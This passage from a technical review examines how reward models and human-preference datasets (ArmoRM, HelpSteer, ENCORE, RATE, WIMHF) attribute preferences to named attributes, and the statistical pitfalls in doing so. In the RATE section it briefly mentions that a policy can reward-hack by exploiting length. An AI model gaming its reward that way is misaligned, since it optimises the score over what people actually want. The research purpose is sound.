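$R_c$ and $R_r$ are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. Because ratings lie between 0 and 1 and are averaged with weights that add up to 1, the differences between scores are small. The parameter $\beta$, which starts at 100, scales them up. With a lead of 0.05, the chosen response has a 51% chance of winning without $\beta$ and a 99% chance with $\beta=100$. Wang, Xiong and colleagues misprint the denominator in their ArmoRM blog post as $e^{R_c+R_r}$, where it should be a sum of two exponentials. The misprinted loss simplifies to $R_r$, so training on it would push down the scores of rejected responses and ignore the chosen ones.

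### How much of ArmoRM's gain comes from the gating network

ArmoRM started from a Llama 3 reward model with 8 billion parameters and a single output. Wang, Xiong and colleagues compared the two on RewardBench and also tested a version of ArmoRM with fixed weights, learned from the same preference data:

| | Starting model | ArmoRM, fixed weights | ArmoRM, gating network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 99.4% | 99.4% | 96.9% |
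| Chat-Hard | 65.1% | 62.3% | 76.8% |
| Safety | 87.8% | 90.2% | 92.2% |
| Reasoning | 86.4% | 92.5% | 97.3% |
| Older preference datasets (half weight) | 74.9% | 75.3% | 74.3% |
| Overall | 83.6% | 84.9% | 89.0% |

ArmoRM also had much more training data, so the overall gain of 5.4 points does not show that named attributes improve a reward model. Its regression head learned from about 585,000 rated examples and its gating network from roughly a million preference pairs. These pairs included 80,000 about steps in mathematical solutions and 50,000 about code, which may explain some of the improvement in Reasoning. A fairer comparison would be with a new black-box output trained on the same hidden states and pairs.

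The fixed-weight version is a better control for the gating network itself, since it had the same attributes, verbosity correction and preference data. It scored only 1.3 points above the starting model, and did worse on Chat-Hard. Letting the weights vary with the prompt added the other 4.1 points. Part of this gain could come from the model's larger size, since it used about 6.3 million parameters to set the weights instead of 19.

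Even this comparison provides little evidence about whether the scores need to correspond to named attributes. Any mixture of attribute scores is a single weighted sum of the hidden state, so the gating network in effect picks a different sum for each prompt from those the 19 attributes allow. Nineteen unnamed sums learned directly from preferences might have worked just as well, but Wang, Xiong and colleagues do not report testing this.

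### Synonyms for "beautiful"

Wang, Xiong and colleagues demonstrate ArmoRM on an example drawn at random from HelpSteer. The prompt asks for synonyms of "beautiful". The response lists nine words, repeats "stunning" and includes "beautifully", which isn't a synonym. ArmoRM predicts reasonable ratings of 2.8 for helpfulness, 2.9 for correctness and 3.5 for coherence, where the human rater gave 3, 3 and 4.

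The demonstration then prints the three coefficients with the largest magnitudes:

| Attribute | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Code complexity (CodeUltraFeedback) | 0.199 |
| Verbosity (HelpSteer) | −0.109 |
| Instruction following (UltraFeedback) | 0.079 |

The code-complexity output was trained only on programming answers, so on a list of adjectives it may reflect some general property of text that helps predict preferences. This is more plausible than the literal reading, that the complexity of the code matters most when someone asks for synonyms. The gating network was trained to rank pairs correctly, with no penalty for relying on an attribute whose name made no sense for the prompt.

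The coefficient on verbosity needs a different reading. A gating weight can't be negative, so the minus sign must come from the correction for length. Expanding the final score gives

$$R=\sum_k g_k(x)\,\hat a_k-\Big(\sum_k g_k(x)\,\lambda_k\Big)\hat a_{\text{verb}}.$$

The coefficient on verbosity is its gating weight minus the sum in brackets. The values of $\lambda_k$ are the same for every prompt and come from a different dataset, UltraFeedback. The coefficient of −0.109 therefore largely reflects how verbosity correlated with other scores in UltraFeedback, and doesn't necessarily mean that people want a short answer to this question.

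An attribute's contribution to a preference also depends on how much the responses' scores for it differ, not just on its coefficient. If every list of synonyms got about the same score for code complexity, that score would add about the same amount to each and have little effect on which one won. The demonstration scores only one response, so it doesn't show how much code complexity would matter in a comparison. It does show that a developer who printed the largest coefficients to find out why a response scored well could be misled.

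### Why correlated attributes make weights unstable

Odd weights can appear even when every attribute suits the prompt, because attributes that rise and fall together leave little information about which of them deserves the credit. Statisticians measure the problem with the variance inflation factor. For two attributes with correlation $\rho$, it is

$$\text{VIF}=\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}.$$

The variance inflation factor is how many times larger the variance of an estimated weight is than it would be if the attributes were uncorrelated. Helpfulness and correctness correlate at 0.943 in HelpSteer2, which gives a factor of $1/(1-0.943^2)\approx 9.0$. The standard error of each weight is therefore three times as large, and a researcher would need nine times as much data to estimate the weights with the same precision.

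The ranking barely changes, however. Part of the goodness score combines helpfulness and correctness, with weights of 0.65 and 0.8. HelpSteer2's published correlation and standard deviations imply that moving all the weight to helpfulness would give a score that correlates with the original combination at 0.98, and moving it all to correctness would give one that correlates at 0.99. These two sets of weights would rank most responses the same way, even though one ignores correctness and the other ignores helpfulness.

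NVIDIA's two searches show this kind of instability. The weight on helpfulness was 41% of the weight on correctness for the larger model and 81% for the smaller one. A change in people's priorities can't explain the difference, because both models learned from the same ratings and the team tuned both sets of weights on the same benchmark. The models may have made different errors in predicting the ratings, and with attributes this closely correlated, small differences in error are enough to change the weights a lot.

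Collecting more pairs reduces random error in the weights but does not remove the effect of rating errors. A regression needs responses whose helpfulness and correctness ratings differ in order to weight the two attributes separately. The reliability figures for HelpSteer2 imply that these differences are no larger than independent rating errors would produce, so weights based on them may reflect those errors more than people's priorities.

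ArmoRM's attribute weights are especially hard to interpret because its gating network can shift weight between near-duplicates, such as correctness and truthfulness, with almost no loss of accuracy.

*Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* reports that each judge's importance was stable across 20 training runs of its additive model. Honesty, harmlessness and depth of explanation consistently contributed least. But the runs differed in their random starting point, and an additive model can reach the same weights each time even if a slightly different dataset would have produced different ones. Honesty's low importance could also mean that other judges' scores already contained most of the same information. A stronger test would repeat the training on different samples of the data and with some of the judges left out.

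Another way to handle correlated criteria is to give less weight to those that overlap. *MatrixReward* (2026) does this and then combines these weights with ratings of each criterion's importance. This limits double counting, but the developer has to choose how to combine the weights with the ratings. Multiplying them gave an average of 60.0 across four writing and chat benchmarks, adding them in fixed proportions gave between 61.5 and 62.0, and the paper's own rule gave 63.0.

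A model can predict preferences well even if its weights don't show which attributes people respond to. Finding that out requires experiments that vary one attribute at a time.

### Weights from the spread of ratings

ENCORE sets its weights without using preferences at all. Li and colleagues worked with ten safety rules, such as that a response should not stereotype people by race or gender. They had Llama 3 70B score about 70,000 pairs of responses on each rule, and then measured the entropy of each rule's scores:

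$$H_k=-\sum_s p_k(s)\log p_k(s),$$

where $p_k(s)$ is the share of responses that received score $s$. Entropy is zero if every response gets the same score and highest if all scores are equally common.

For each rule, the researchers also checked how often the response that people had chosen got the higher score. Rules with higher entropy were less accurate. The correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.84 on one dataset of human preferences, −0.96 on another and −0.93 on the two combined, though each figure rests on only ten rules. ENCORE therefore gives high-entropy rules less weight:

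$$w_k=\frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}},\qquad \tau=2.$$

The penalty for high entropy is mild. On a 1-to-5 scale, a rule that gives 90% of responses a 5 and spreads the rest evenly over the other four scores has an entropy of 0.46, while a rule that uses all five scores equally has an entropy of 1.61. The first rule gets about 1.8 times the weight of the second.

Li and colleagues tested the weights on the safety tasks in RewardBench, using the same set of predicted scores each time:

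| Weights | First language model | Second language model |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 85.5% | 77.7% |
| Random | 84.2% | 80.6% |
| Gating network | 86.0% | not reported |
| ENCORE | 88.5% | 83.1% |

ENCORE did best with both models and needed no extra training. With the first model, most of its lead over equal weights came from one task, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. With the second, even random weights beat equal weights by almost three points, so equal weights were a weak baseline there. The gating network scored only half a point higher than equal weights, a far smaller gain than in ArmoRM, perhaps because all the prompts concerned safety and there was less reason to vary the weights.

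The theory behind the method is weaker than these results. Li and colleagues prove that a rule of maximum entropy gets almost no weight when a model learns its weights from preferences. But the proof assumes that such a rule doesn't score the better response higher than the worse one. High entropy doesn't imply this, since a rule could use all five scores equally often and still score the better response higher every time. The method would also give the largest weight to a rule that scored every response 5, because its entropy would be zero, although it could never distinguish two responses. The correlation with accuracy comes from these ten rules and these datasets, and it may not hold for attributes such as verbosity, whose ratings normally vary widely.

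Li and colleagues call the weights highly interpretable, and anyone can recompute them from the ratings. The weights measure how concentrated a language model's scores were, so if the model scored privacy violations less consistently than hate speech, privacy would get a lower weight, however much people cared about it.

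## Testing whether the attributes account for overall judgements

Weights measure only the relative importance of the attributes on the list. If people also respond to something else, such as a confident tone, the weights won't show it. Researchers can test whether the listed attributes account for overall judgements by regressing overall ratings on the attributes, predicting choices made by other people, asking people for their reasons, or changing one attribute to see whether judgements change.

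### Regressing the overall rating on the attributes

The simplest test is to predict each response's overall rating $J_i$ from its attribute ratings and measure how much of the variance the predictions $\hat J_i$ account for:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i (J_i-\hat J_i)^2}{\sum_i (J_i-\bar J)^2}.$$

In HelpSteer, the other four attributes explained 73.0% of the variance in helpfulness. Helpfulness had a standard deviation of 0.98 points, so predictions based on those attributes were typically off by about half a point on the 0–4 scale. Wang and colleagues describe the result as "a comprehensive understanding of the factors driving helpfulness".

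Correctness accounts for nearly all of the explained variance in helpfulness. Its correlation with helpfulness was 0.8525, so it explains $0.8525^2\approx 72.7\%$ of the variance by itself, and the other three attributes add about 0.3 percentage points. Wang and colleagues found that every attribute made a statistically significant contribution, but with 37,120 responses even a tiny contribution can be significant. Coherence alone would explain 40% of the variance, but it adds little to correctness because the two mostly carry the same information about helpfulness.

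The unexplained 27% of the variance in helpfulness scores could be noise or latent factors. If each rater would give exactly the same scores again next week, the 27% reflects qualities that aren't on the list, or ways of combining the attributes that a weighted sum can't express. If raters' helpfulness scores vary from day to day, the attributes may already explain everything that stays the same. An $R^2$ of 73.0% is consistent with both cases. Repeated ratings of the same responses would help to tell them apart, but HelpSteer has only one rater per response.

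The 73% is also hard to interpret because the same person gave all five ratings. In an experiment by Hosking and colleagues, one group of crowdworkers gave responses only an overall score, while another group checked them for errors first. For almost every type of error, the error ratings correlated more strongly with the second group's overall scores than with the first group's. Hosking and colleagues conclude that looking for particular errors primes people to base their overall judgement on them. Another possible reason is that someone who wrongly sees an error will also lower the overall score. In either case, a regression on one person's ratings exaggerates how well the attributes would explain the judgement of someone who had never seen the list of attributes.

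The attributes appear to account for even more in HelpSteer2, where correctness correlated at 0.943 with helpfulness and so alone explains 89% of its variance. Wang and colleagues suggest that factual accuracy mattered more in this dataset because nearly all the responses were coherent. But HelpSteer2 also averaged several raters' scores, which removes some noise, and its correctness ratings were more spread out, which tends to raise a correlation.

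Correctness and helpfulness may also be near-synonyms. A regression of people's weight in pounds on their weight in kilograms would explain 100% of the variance, but not why some people are heavier. Correctness and helpfulness are not as close as pounds and kilograms, but their definitions overlap, and the reliability calculation suggested that HelpSteer2's raters made related errors on both. The 89% may therefore reflect a single judgement that raters recorded under both labels.

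To test whether raters can separate correctness from helpfulness, researchers could use responses that should score differently on the two, such as an accurate and complete answer that is five times as long as the user wanted. Raters should give this answer full marks for correctness but not for helpfulness. If raters lower both scores, the correctness ratings can't usefully explain the helpfulness ratings.

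### Restricted range

A regression can also make an important attribute look unimportant. The correlation between an attribute $a$ and the overall rating $J$ is

$$r=b\,\frac{\mathrm{SD}(a)}{\mathrm{SD}(J)},$$

where $b$ is the slope, the average difference in the overall rating that goes with one more point of the attribute. If most responses have nearly the same level of the attribute, $\mathrm{SD}(a)$ is small and so is the correlation, even when each point makes a large difference.

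Coherence in HelpSteer2 is an example. With an average of 3.64 out of 4, it left little room for responses to differ, and Wang and colleagues give this as the likely reason that its correlation with helpfulness fell. The published correlations and standard deviations are enough to calculate the slopes, which the HelpSteer2 paper does not report:

| | Correlation, HelpSteer | Correlation, HelpSteer2 | Slope, HelpSteer | Slope, HelpSteer2 |
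|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.10 |

The correlation between coherence and helpfulness was lower in HelpSteer2 than in HelpSteer, even though a one-point difference in coherence went with a larger difference in helpfulness. Coherence varied less in HelpSteer2, with a standard deviation of 0.65 instead of 0.77. The usual formula for restricted range, which assumes that nothing else changes, predicts that this would lower the correlation only to 0.57. The correlation could fall further because helpfulness varied more in HelpSteer2, with a standard deviation of 1.27 instead of 0.98, so coherence accounted for a smaller share of its variance.

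Wang and colleagues also infer from the lower correlations that complexity and verbosity influenced the raters less in HelpSteer2. The slopes support this for verbosity but not for complexity. But the slopes are only a rough guide, because they don't hold the other attributes fixed. HelpSteer2's raters also saw responses in pairs, which may have led them to spread out their helpfulness scores and so raised all the slopes.

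The same problem affects rare errors. Hosking and colleagues predicted overall ratings from ten types of error using a Lasso regression, which sets a predictor's weight to zero if that predictor improves the fit too little. Four types got a weight of zero, each of which occurred in less than 1% of the 900 responses. Accounting for an error that appears in fewer than nine responses can hardly improve the overall fit, however much the error bothers raters. Hosking and colleagues expect harmful content and poor fluency to lower ratings in general, but the models rarely produced either.

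### Predicting other people's choices

A better test has one group score each response on the attributes and a different group choose the response they prefer from each pair. The researcher fits a model that predicts the choices from the differences in attribute scores, then tests it on pairs that were not used to fit it. Using separate groups prevents one rater's general impression of a response from influencing both the scores and the choices, although an impression shared by both groups could still link them.

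AUC is a convenient measure of how well the model predicts people's choices. Suppose the model scores each pair of responses by how strongly it favours the first. It gives scores of 0.9 and 0.2 to two pairs in which people chose the first response, and 0.5 and −0.4 to two pairs in which they chose the second. There are four ways to match a pair from the first group with one from the second. The pair from the first group has the higher score in three of them, so the AUC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

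An AUC is hard to judge by itself, because nobody knows in advance how predictable the choices are. Researchers can therefore train a black-box reward model on the same choices and compare the two:

$$\text{share of signal}=\frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{attributes}}-0.5}{\text{AUC}_{\text{black box}}-0.5}.$$

In an invented example, the attributes reach an AUC of 0.68 and the black box reaches 0.74. Chance is 0.5, so the attributes account for $0.18/0.24=75\%$ of the black box's improvement over chance. Dividing 0.68 by 0.74 would give 92%, which is misleading because even useless attributes would get $0.5/0.74=68\%$.

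Errors in the attribute scores could explain some or all of the missing quarter, without any latent factors. So could a model that combines the scores badly, for example by using the same weights for every prompt. Adding raters and using a more flexible model would show how much of the gap these problems cause. Even a share of 100% would not rule out latent factors, because a confident tone could raise both a response's correctness score and its chance of being chosen.

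The black box can fall short of the noise ceiling, which is the best any model could do given how consistent people are. Suppose that in every pair, 80% of people would choose the same response. A perfect model would always predict the majority's choice, so it would be right about 80% of individual choices and have an AUC of 0.80. In the invented example, the attributes would then capture $0.18/0.30=60\%$ of the predictable signal, and the black box would capture 80%.

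Researchers can estimate the ceiling by having several people judge the same pairs. If 80% of people prefer one response in each pair, two people chosen at random will agree $0.8^2+0.2^2=68\%$ of the time, and the best possible accuracy is 80%. But people would also agree 68% of the time if they all agreed about 36% of the pairs and chose at random in the rest, and then the best possible accuracy would be only 68%. The best possible AUC is about 0.80 in both cases, because a perfect model would score the toss-ups between the pairs where everyone prefers the first response and those where everyone prefers the second. This is one reason to use AUC instead of accuracy for the comparison.

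The estimate also depends on which judgements the researchers keep. A ceiling based on HelpSteer2's filtered ratings would be too high for a new rater's judgements. Where disagreement reflects taste, a model given the identity of the person choosing could exceed a ceiling based on agreement between people.

Comparing the attributes with a weak black box overstates how much of the preference signal they capture. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) tested ten language models on HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which people chose between two chatbot responses. When the models learned from the text alone, their AUC stayed below 0.74. Adding four measurements (length, toxicity, whether the response was a refusal, and its similarity to the prompt) raised the best AUC to 0.84. All four can be calculated from the text, so the text-only models missed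 information that was in their input. Attributes that captured 75% of the signal relative to a black box with an AUC of 0.74 would capture only 53% relative to one with an AUC of 0.84.

Some researchers have used attributes to predict choices without testing whether their list of attributes is complete. In *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025) studied explanations that language models gave when solving maths and logic problems. They used existing human choices for 1,367 questions from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, and for 80 questions from MT Bench. Three language models scored the explanations on twelve attributes, and the researchers also scored a sample. They trained a model made of decision trees to predict the human choices from these scores, and used SHAP to estimate how much each attribute contributed to each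 prediction.

Correctness, plausibility and completeness ranked near the top most often. This ranking can't show that the twelve attributes are enough to account for people's choices, because it only compares the attributes with one another. Some would rank highest even if all twelve together predicted choices only slightly better than chance.

Li and colleagues' results raise doubts about how to interpret correctness. Plausibility, which they define as whether an explanation sounds right "regardless of truth", ranked above correctness on both datasets when GPT-4o did the scoring. The results also depended on which model scored the explanations. On MT Bench, conciseness counted against an explanation when GPT-4o scored it and in its favour when Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did. The human choices were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the attribute scores or from how the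 decision trees used them.

A program can also find the features. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025) reports that a small number of readable features found this way account for most of the signal in seven datasets.

### Comparing choices with the reasons people give

Predicting which response people will choose cannot show why they choose it, so researchers also ask them. PRISM surveyed participants on how much each attribute mattered to them in general. After each conversation, it asked them why they preferred the response they had rated highest. For example, they used a slider to show how important the statement "I chose this response because it was well-written" was to their choice.

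Kirk and colleagues averaged each participant's answers across all their conversations and compared the averages with the survey. The two were only weakly correlated, so someone who called an attribute important in the survey was not much more likely than others to give it as a reason for a choice.

Kirk and colleagues offer several explanations, using safety as an example. People may find it hard to say what they want outside a real conversation, or may claim to care about safety because they think they should. They may care about safety but find none of the available responses safe. Or safety may never come up, for example when someone asks for gift ideas. The last two explanations are compatible with people knowing their own values.

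Restricted range may also partly explain the weak correlations. Participants' answers about their choices clustered near the top of the scale, and so did their survey answers about factuality, fluency and helpfulness. When almost everyone gives almost the same answer, two sets of answers can't correlate strongly. This explains less about the result for alignment with a participant's own values, where the survey answers varied much more.

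The reasons people gave for their choice closely followed their ratings of the response on each attribute, though less closely for safety. But they rated the attributes only for the response they liked best. If all the responses were equally factual, a person could rate the favourite highly for factuality and name that as a reason, even though factuality could not have decided the choice.

Both the survey and the stated reasons are self-reports, so their weak correlation doesn't show which, if either, matches what people respond to. Finding out requires looking at the choices themselves. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measures which traits people's choices favour, giving positive scores to traits they favour and negative scores to traits they go against. In PRISM, being more verbose scored 0.26 and being more concise −0.23. The choices in two other datasets also favoured verbose responses, with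 scores of 0.34 and 0.16.

Some people who wrote comments in PRISM's survey had asked for short answers. This need not be a contradiction, because they were a minority and may have chosen differently from everyone else. The researchers had also instructed the models to keep responses to about 50 words, so a person who dislikes long answers could still prefer 60 words to 20.

### Changing one attribute at a time

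An experiment avoids most of these problems. If a researcher changes one property of a response and keeps everything else the same, any change in people's judgements must come from that property.

Hosking and colleagues came close to this in their experiment with cautious and assertive responses, in which separate groups of crowdworkers rated quality, errors and assertiveness. The crowdworkers and the researchers found factual errors in these percentages of responses:

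| Instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive responses, where the researchers found the most. The crowdworkers' rate was a little over half the researchers' rate for cautious responses, and about an eleventh of it for assertive ones. The researchers checked 300 responses for each type of error, or only about 60 for each of the five versions of the instructions, so it is uncertain whether the assertive responses contained more errors than the cautious ones. It is much clearer that crowdworkers missed most of the errors in the assertive responses.

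The instructions affected length and refusal rates as well as tone. Cautious responses tended to be shorter, which left less room for mistakes, and 24% of them were refusals, compared with 3.5% of responses written without an instruction. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of the main analysis, so the remaining cautious responses may have answered easier questions. They report that including refusals does not significantly change the conclusions.

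Tone also affected overall quality ratings. The assertive version scored slightly higher than the neutral one, and the cautious version scored lowest. Across all responses, assertiveness and quality ratings had a correlation of 0.68, but this alone can't show which influenced the other.

Another part of the study varied relevance by showing some crowdworkers a response that the same model had written to a different prompt. As expected, crowdworkers rated these responses lower on relevance. But they also marked them as containing more factual errors and more self-contradictions, even though the guidelines told them to judge facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that a poor first impression lowered the other ratings too, which would be a halo effect.

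### Rewriting twice

Writing new responses with a different instruction can change many things at once. A more precise method is to have a language model change one attribute of an existing response, but language models make other changes too. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o corrected spelling mistakes even when told to change nothing else.

They demonstrated the problem with film reviews, using an attribute that should not matter: whether a review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. Then they had GPT-4o rewrite each review to reverse the attribute, rewrite the result to reverse it back, and scored every version with a reward model. For one review, the scores were:

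| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel costs two points. The cost really comes from the typos, which GPT-4o removed. Comparing the two rewrites gives a difference of zero, because neither has typos. For a response $y$ that has the attribute, with $y'$ as the rewrite without it and $y''$ as the rewrite that restores it, the two estimates are

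$$\delta_{\text{single}}=R(y)-R(y'),\qquad \delta_{\text{double}}=R(y'')-R(y').$$

RATE averages the second difference over many responses. As the researchers added more typos, the estimate from single rewrites moved further below zero, while the estimate from double rewrites stayed close to zero.

Reber and colleagues prove that the average is correct under two assumptions. The first is that the unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, so GPT-4o must be as likely to fix typos when it adds the attribute as when it removes it. The second is that the unwanted changes affect the reward by the same amount whether or not the attribute is present.

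The first assumption is plausible for spelling but less so for broad attributes. Making a response more helpful usually means adding information, and making it less helpful usually means removing some. Because these edits change length in opposite directions, the changes do not cancel out, and the estimated effect of helpfulness would include part of the effect of length. That counts as an error unless the extra information is part of what "helpful" means, which is why Reber and colleagues stress the wording of the instruction.

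Reber and colleagues then applied RATE to several reward models that scored well on RewardBench. A simple comparison of average rewards gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than RATE did, and a smaller effect for sentiment. They suggest that much of the "length bias" reported for reward models may come from comparing responses that also differ in other ways. Length could still be a target for reward hacking, since a policy can exploit anything that correlates with a higher score. They also tested a reward model designed to remove an earlier model's length bias. The improvement measured with RATE was smaller than it first appeared, and the new model may have started to penalise complexity.

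These results apply only to reward models. Scoring thousands of rewrites with a reward model is cheap, and producing two rewrites for each of 25,000 film reviews cost about $60. But people's preferences may depend on length even if a reward model's scores do not.

The same limit applies to a related method in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024). Given a pair of responses, GPT-4o either worsens the one the reward model prefers or improves the other, changing one of 15 attributes each time. In one example, a student asks for advice about exams. Making the preferred response vague lowers its reward but leaves it ahead, while making it encourage cheating reverses the preference. This concretely explains a single comparison, but a reversal also depends on how close the two scores were at the start. Changing a minor attribute can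 reverse a near-tie, and changing an important one can fail to reverse a lopsided pair. Each response is also rewritten only once, so unwanted changes can affect the result.

Researchers could use double rewriting with people by asking them to choose between $y'$ and $y''$ instead of scoring both with a reward model. To test whether a list of attributes accounts for people's preferences, they would change an unlisted attribute, such as tone, and check that the listed ones stayed the same. If the change still affected people's choices, the list would be missing something. Checking the listed attributes would require people who can verify the facts, because a more assertive tone would probably raise ordinary raters' correctness ratings.

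## Finding factors that nobody listed

An experimenter has to guess which unlisted attribute might matter before rewriting a response to change it. Preference data can suggest candidates. Researchers have developed several ways to search it for differences between responses that correlate with people's choices, and they use language models to describe those differences.

### From pairs of responses to named features

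*What's In My Human Feedback?* presents one of these methods, WIMHF. It first converts each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its content and style. It then subtracts one response's embedding from the other's, which removes much of what they share. In the paper's example, someone asks whether a hot dog is a sandwich. One response uses emojis and says the answer depends on individual beliefs, while the other says yes. Both are about hot dogs, so the subtraction should mostly leave the emojis and the hedging.

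The result is still a list of 1,536 numbers that nobody can read. WIMHF therefore trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a dense vector as a few active features:

$$e(y_1)-e(y_2)\approx b+\sum_{j=1}^{32} z_j f_j.$$

Here $e(y)$ is the embedding of response $y$, and $b$ is a constant. Each $f_j$ is a direction that the network learns from the dataset, and $z_j$ measures how far the two responses differ in that direction. $z_j$ is positive when $y_1$ has more of the feature than $y_2$ and negative when it has less. On average, only about four of the 32 values are nonzero. The network learns to reconstruct the differences between responses without data on which response people chose.

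Next, the language model GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what distinguishes the responses, for example "uses emojis". The researchers collect five candidate descriptions this way and test each on 300 other pairs. For each pair, a smaller model marks which response fits the description better, or neither. The researchers keep the best description if these marks correlate significantly with $z_j$. On average over seven datasets, about 20 of the 32 features passed this test. Only about five passed when the researchers replaced the autoencoder with principal component analysis, a standard way of summarising data.

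This test is lenient. With 300 pairs and a correction for testing 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass, and the average correlation was 0.33. A description can therefore pass while missing most of what makes the feature active.

The last step relates the features to people's choices. For each feature, WIMHF fits the regression

$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\sigma(\alpha+\beta_j z_j+\gamma\,\ell),$$

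where $\ell$ is the difference in word count. Including $\ell$ keeps a feature from getting credit just because it is more common in longer responses. The paper reports each effect as a change in win rate. In Chatbot Arena, the effect of using headings, lists and bold text is +19 percentage points. This is the gap between a response's predicted chance of winning when it has more of the feature than its rival and when it has less. The order of the responses is random, so a gap of 19 points means that the more heavily formatted response wins about 59.5% of the time when length is equal.

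The researchers call a feature a measurable preference if it differs between the responses in a dataset, and an expressed preference if it also predicts which response people choose. If both responses to every prompt were polite, the dataset could not show whether people value politeness. Finding measurable preferences requires no human choices, so a developer can check whether the responses differ in interesting ways before paying anyone to compare them.

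### How much of the choices the features predict

In a validation test, all the features together predicted choices with a mean AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a black-box reward model with 3 billion parameters. These averages cover five of the seven datasets. They exclude Community Alignment, which contains choices among four responses from a single model, and the Reddit data, where choices are inferred from votes on comments.

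| Dataset | Black-box reward model | Full embeddings | WIMHF's features | Features' share of the black box's signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.716 | 0.712 | 0.700 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.674 | 0.671 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.711 | 0.687 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.833 | 0.770 | 0.717 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.789 | 0.647 | 0.587 | 30% |

The shares average 67%, so a third of the black box's signal is missing. In the column for full embeddings, a regression on all 1,536 numbers captured 77% of the signal on average. About 23 percentage points were therefore missing before the autoencoder reduced the embeddings to a few features, which lost another 10.

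A longer list of features would not help much, since raising the number to 128 did not improve predictions. The embeddings may lack relevant information, such as whether a response suits its prompt, because WIMHF uses only the responses. On HH-RLHF, adding terms that combine the prompt and the response raised the AUC of the full embeddings from 0.647 to 0.674, still far below the reward model's 0.789.

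The researchers chose 32 features because larger autoencoders produced a higher proportion of redundant ones, so this choice isn't evidence that human preferences have about 30 factors. On Community Alignment, an autoencoder with 128 features had 72 distinct ones, compared with 24 for the standard size. The additional features describe real differences between responses, but they don't improve predictions of people's choices.

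The researchers also compared the features with short explanations that some Community Alignment participants had written for their choices. WIMHF never used these explanations. GPT-5 judged whether each of 5,000 explanations matched any of the four features active for that pair of responses. It found a match for 60.4% of them, compared with 33.3% when the researchers substituted four random inactive features. For example, one participant wrote that a list made a cycling route easier to follow, and the strongest feature for that pair was about lists.

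The gap is large, but a third of the explanations matched features that were not active, so some of the matches must be loose or coincidental. GPT-5 also ignored direction, so a participant who disliked lists and one who liked them would both match the feature for lists. The result shows that the features are often about things people notice and mention, but not that these things are the reasons for their choices.

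### The features beside HelpSteer's attributes

Anything people like could fit under HelpSteer's helpfulness, so the useful comparison is with the other four attributes: correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. In this table, the last column is a judgement based on how HelpSteer's guidelines define them:

| WIMHF feature | Dataset | Change in win rate (points) | Fits under one of the four? |
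|---|---|---|---|
| Uses headings, lists and bold text | Chatbot Arena | +19 | No |
| Uses narrative prose instead of lists | Community Alignment | −48 | No |
| Refuses the user's request | Chatbot Arena | −31 | Partly: correctness requires a complete answer |
| Goes along with violent or illegal requests | HH-RLHF | −14 | No |
| Answers directly with practical suggestions | Community Alignment | +36 | Partly: correctness |
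| Expresses uncertainty or deflects | HH-RLHF | −14 | Partly: deflecting leaves the answer incomplete |
| Uses cautious, noncommittal framing | Chatbot Arena | −21 | No |
| Uses a neutral tone without profanity | HH-RLHF | +14 | No |
| Emphasises sustainability | Community Alignment | −34 | Partly: correctness, if the topic is irrelevant |
| Gives a long explanation or personal anecdote | Reddit | +29 | Yes: verbosity |
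| Uses coherent, fluent language | Tulu 3 (a mixture of preference datasets) | +43 | Yes: coherence |

Hedging is the clearest example of a factor that a list of attributes can miss. Two responses can contain the same correct information, be equally coherent and have the same length, even though only one qualifies every sentence. HelpSteer's four explanatory attributes would not distinguish them, but UltraFeedback's honesty attribute might, because it covers how a response expresses uncertainty.

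Formatting, like a confident tone, could still affect HelpSteer's ratings indirectly if raters find lists easier to follow and score them higher for coherence. In a reward model trained on these ratings, a preference for lists would then appear as a preference for coherence.

The table compares definitions, so it can't show how much HelpSteer's attributes would miss in practice. A direct test would have people rate Chatbot Arena responses on the HelpSteer attributes and check whether adding WIMHF's features improved predictions of other people's choices. The improvement might be small if the ratings already reflected formatting and hedging indirectly.

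### Why a feature's name can mislead

Correctness is almost absent from WIMHF's features, but this is only weak evidence that people don't care about it, because the researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as those about maths and code. They expected correctness to dominate people's choices on such questions and doubted that embeddings could represent it. The closest remaining feature was whether a chatbot in Chatbot Arena claims that it can generate images instead of stating that it can't, which had an effect of −3 points.

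The features are also only correlates of preference, as *What's In My Human Feedback?* acknowledges. In Community Alignment, an emphasis on sustainability was associated with a 34-point lower win rate. The examples suggest that this was probably because the advice was irrelevant. Someone asked what to wear to a formal event, and the losing response recommended renting clothes or buying them second-hand to be more eco-friendly. Another person wanted help building a website and got advice about the environmental impact of web hosting. They might have welcomed the same advice if they had asked for it. A general dislike of environmentalism is a less likely explanation, because 75% of participants described themselves as politically left or centre.

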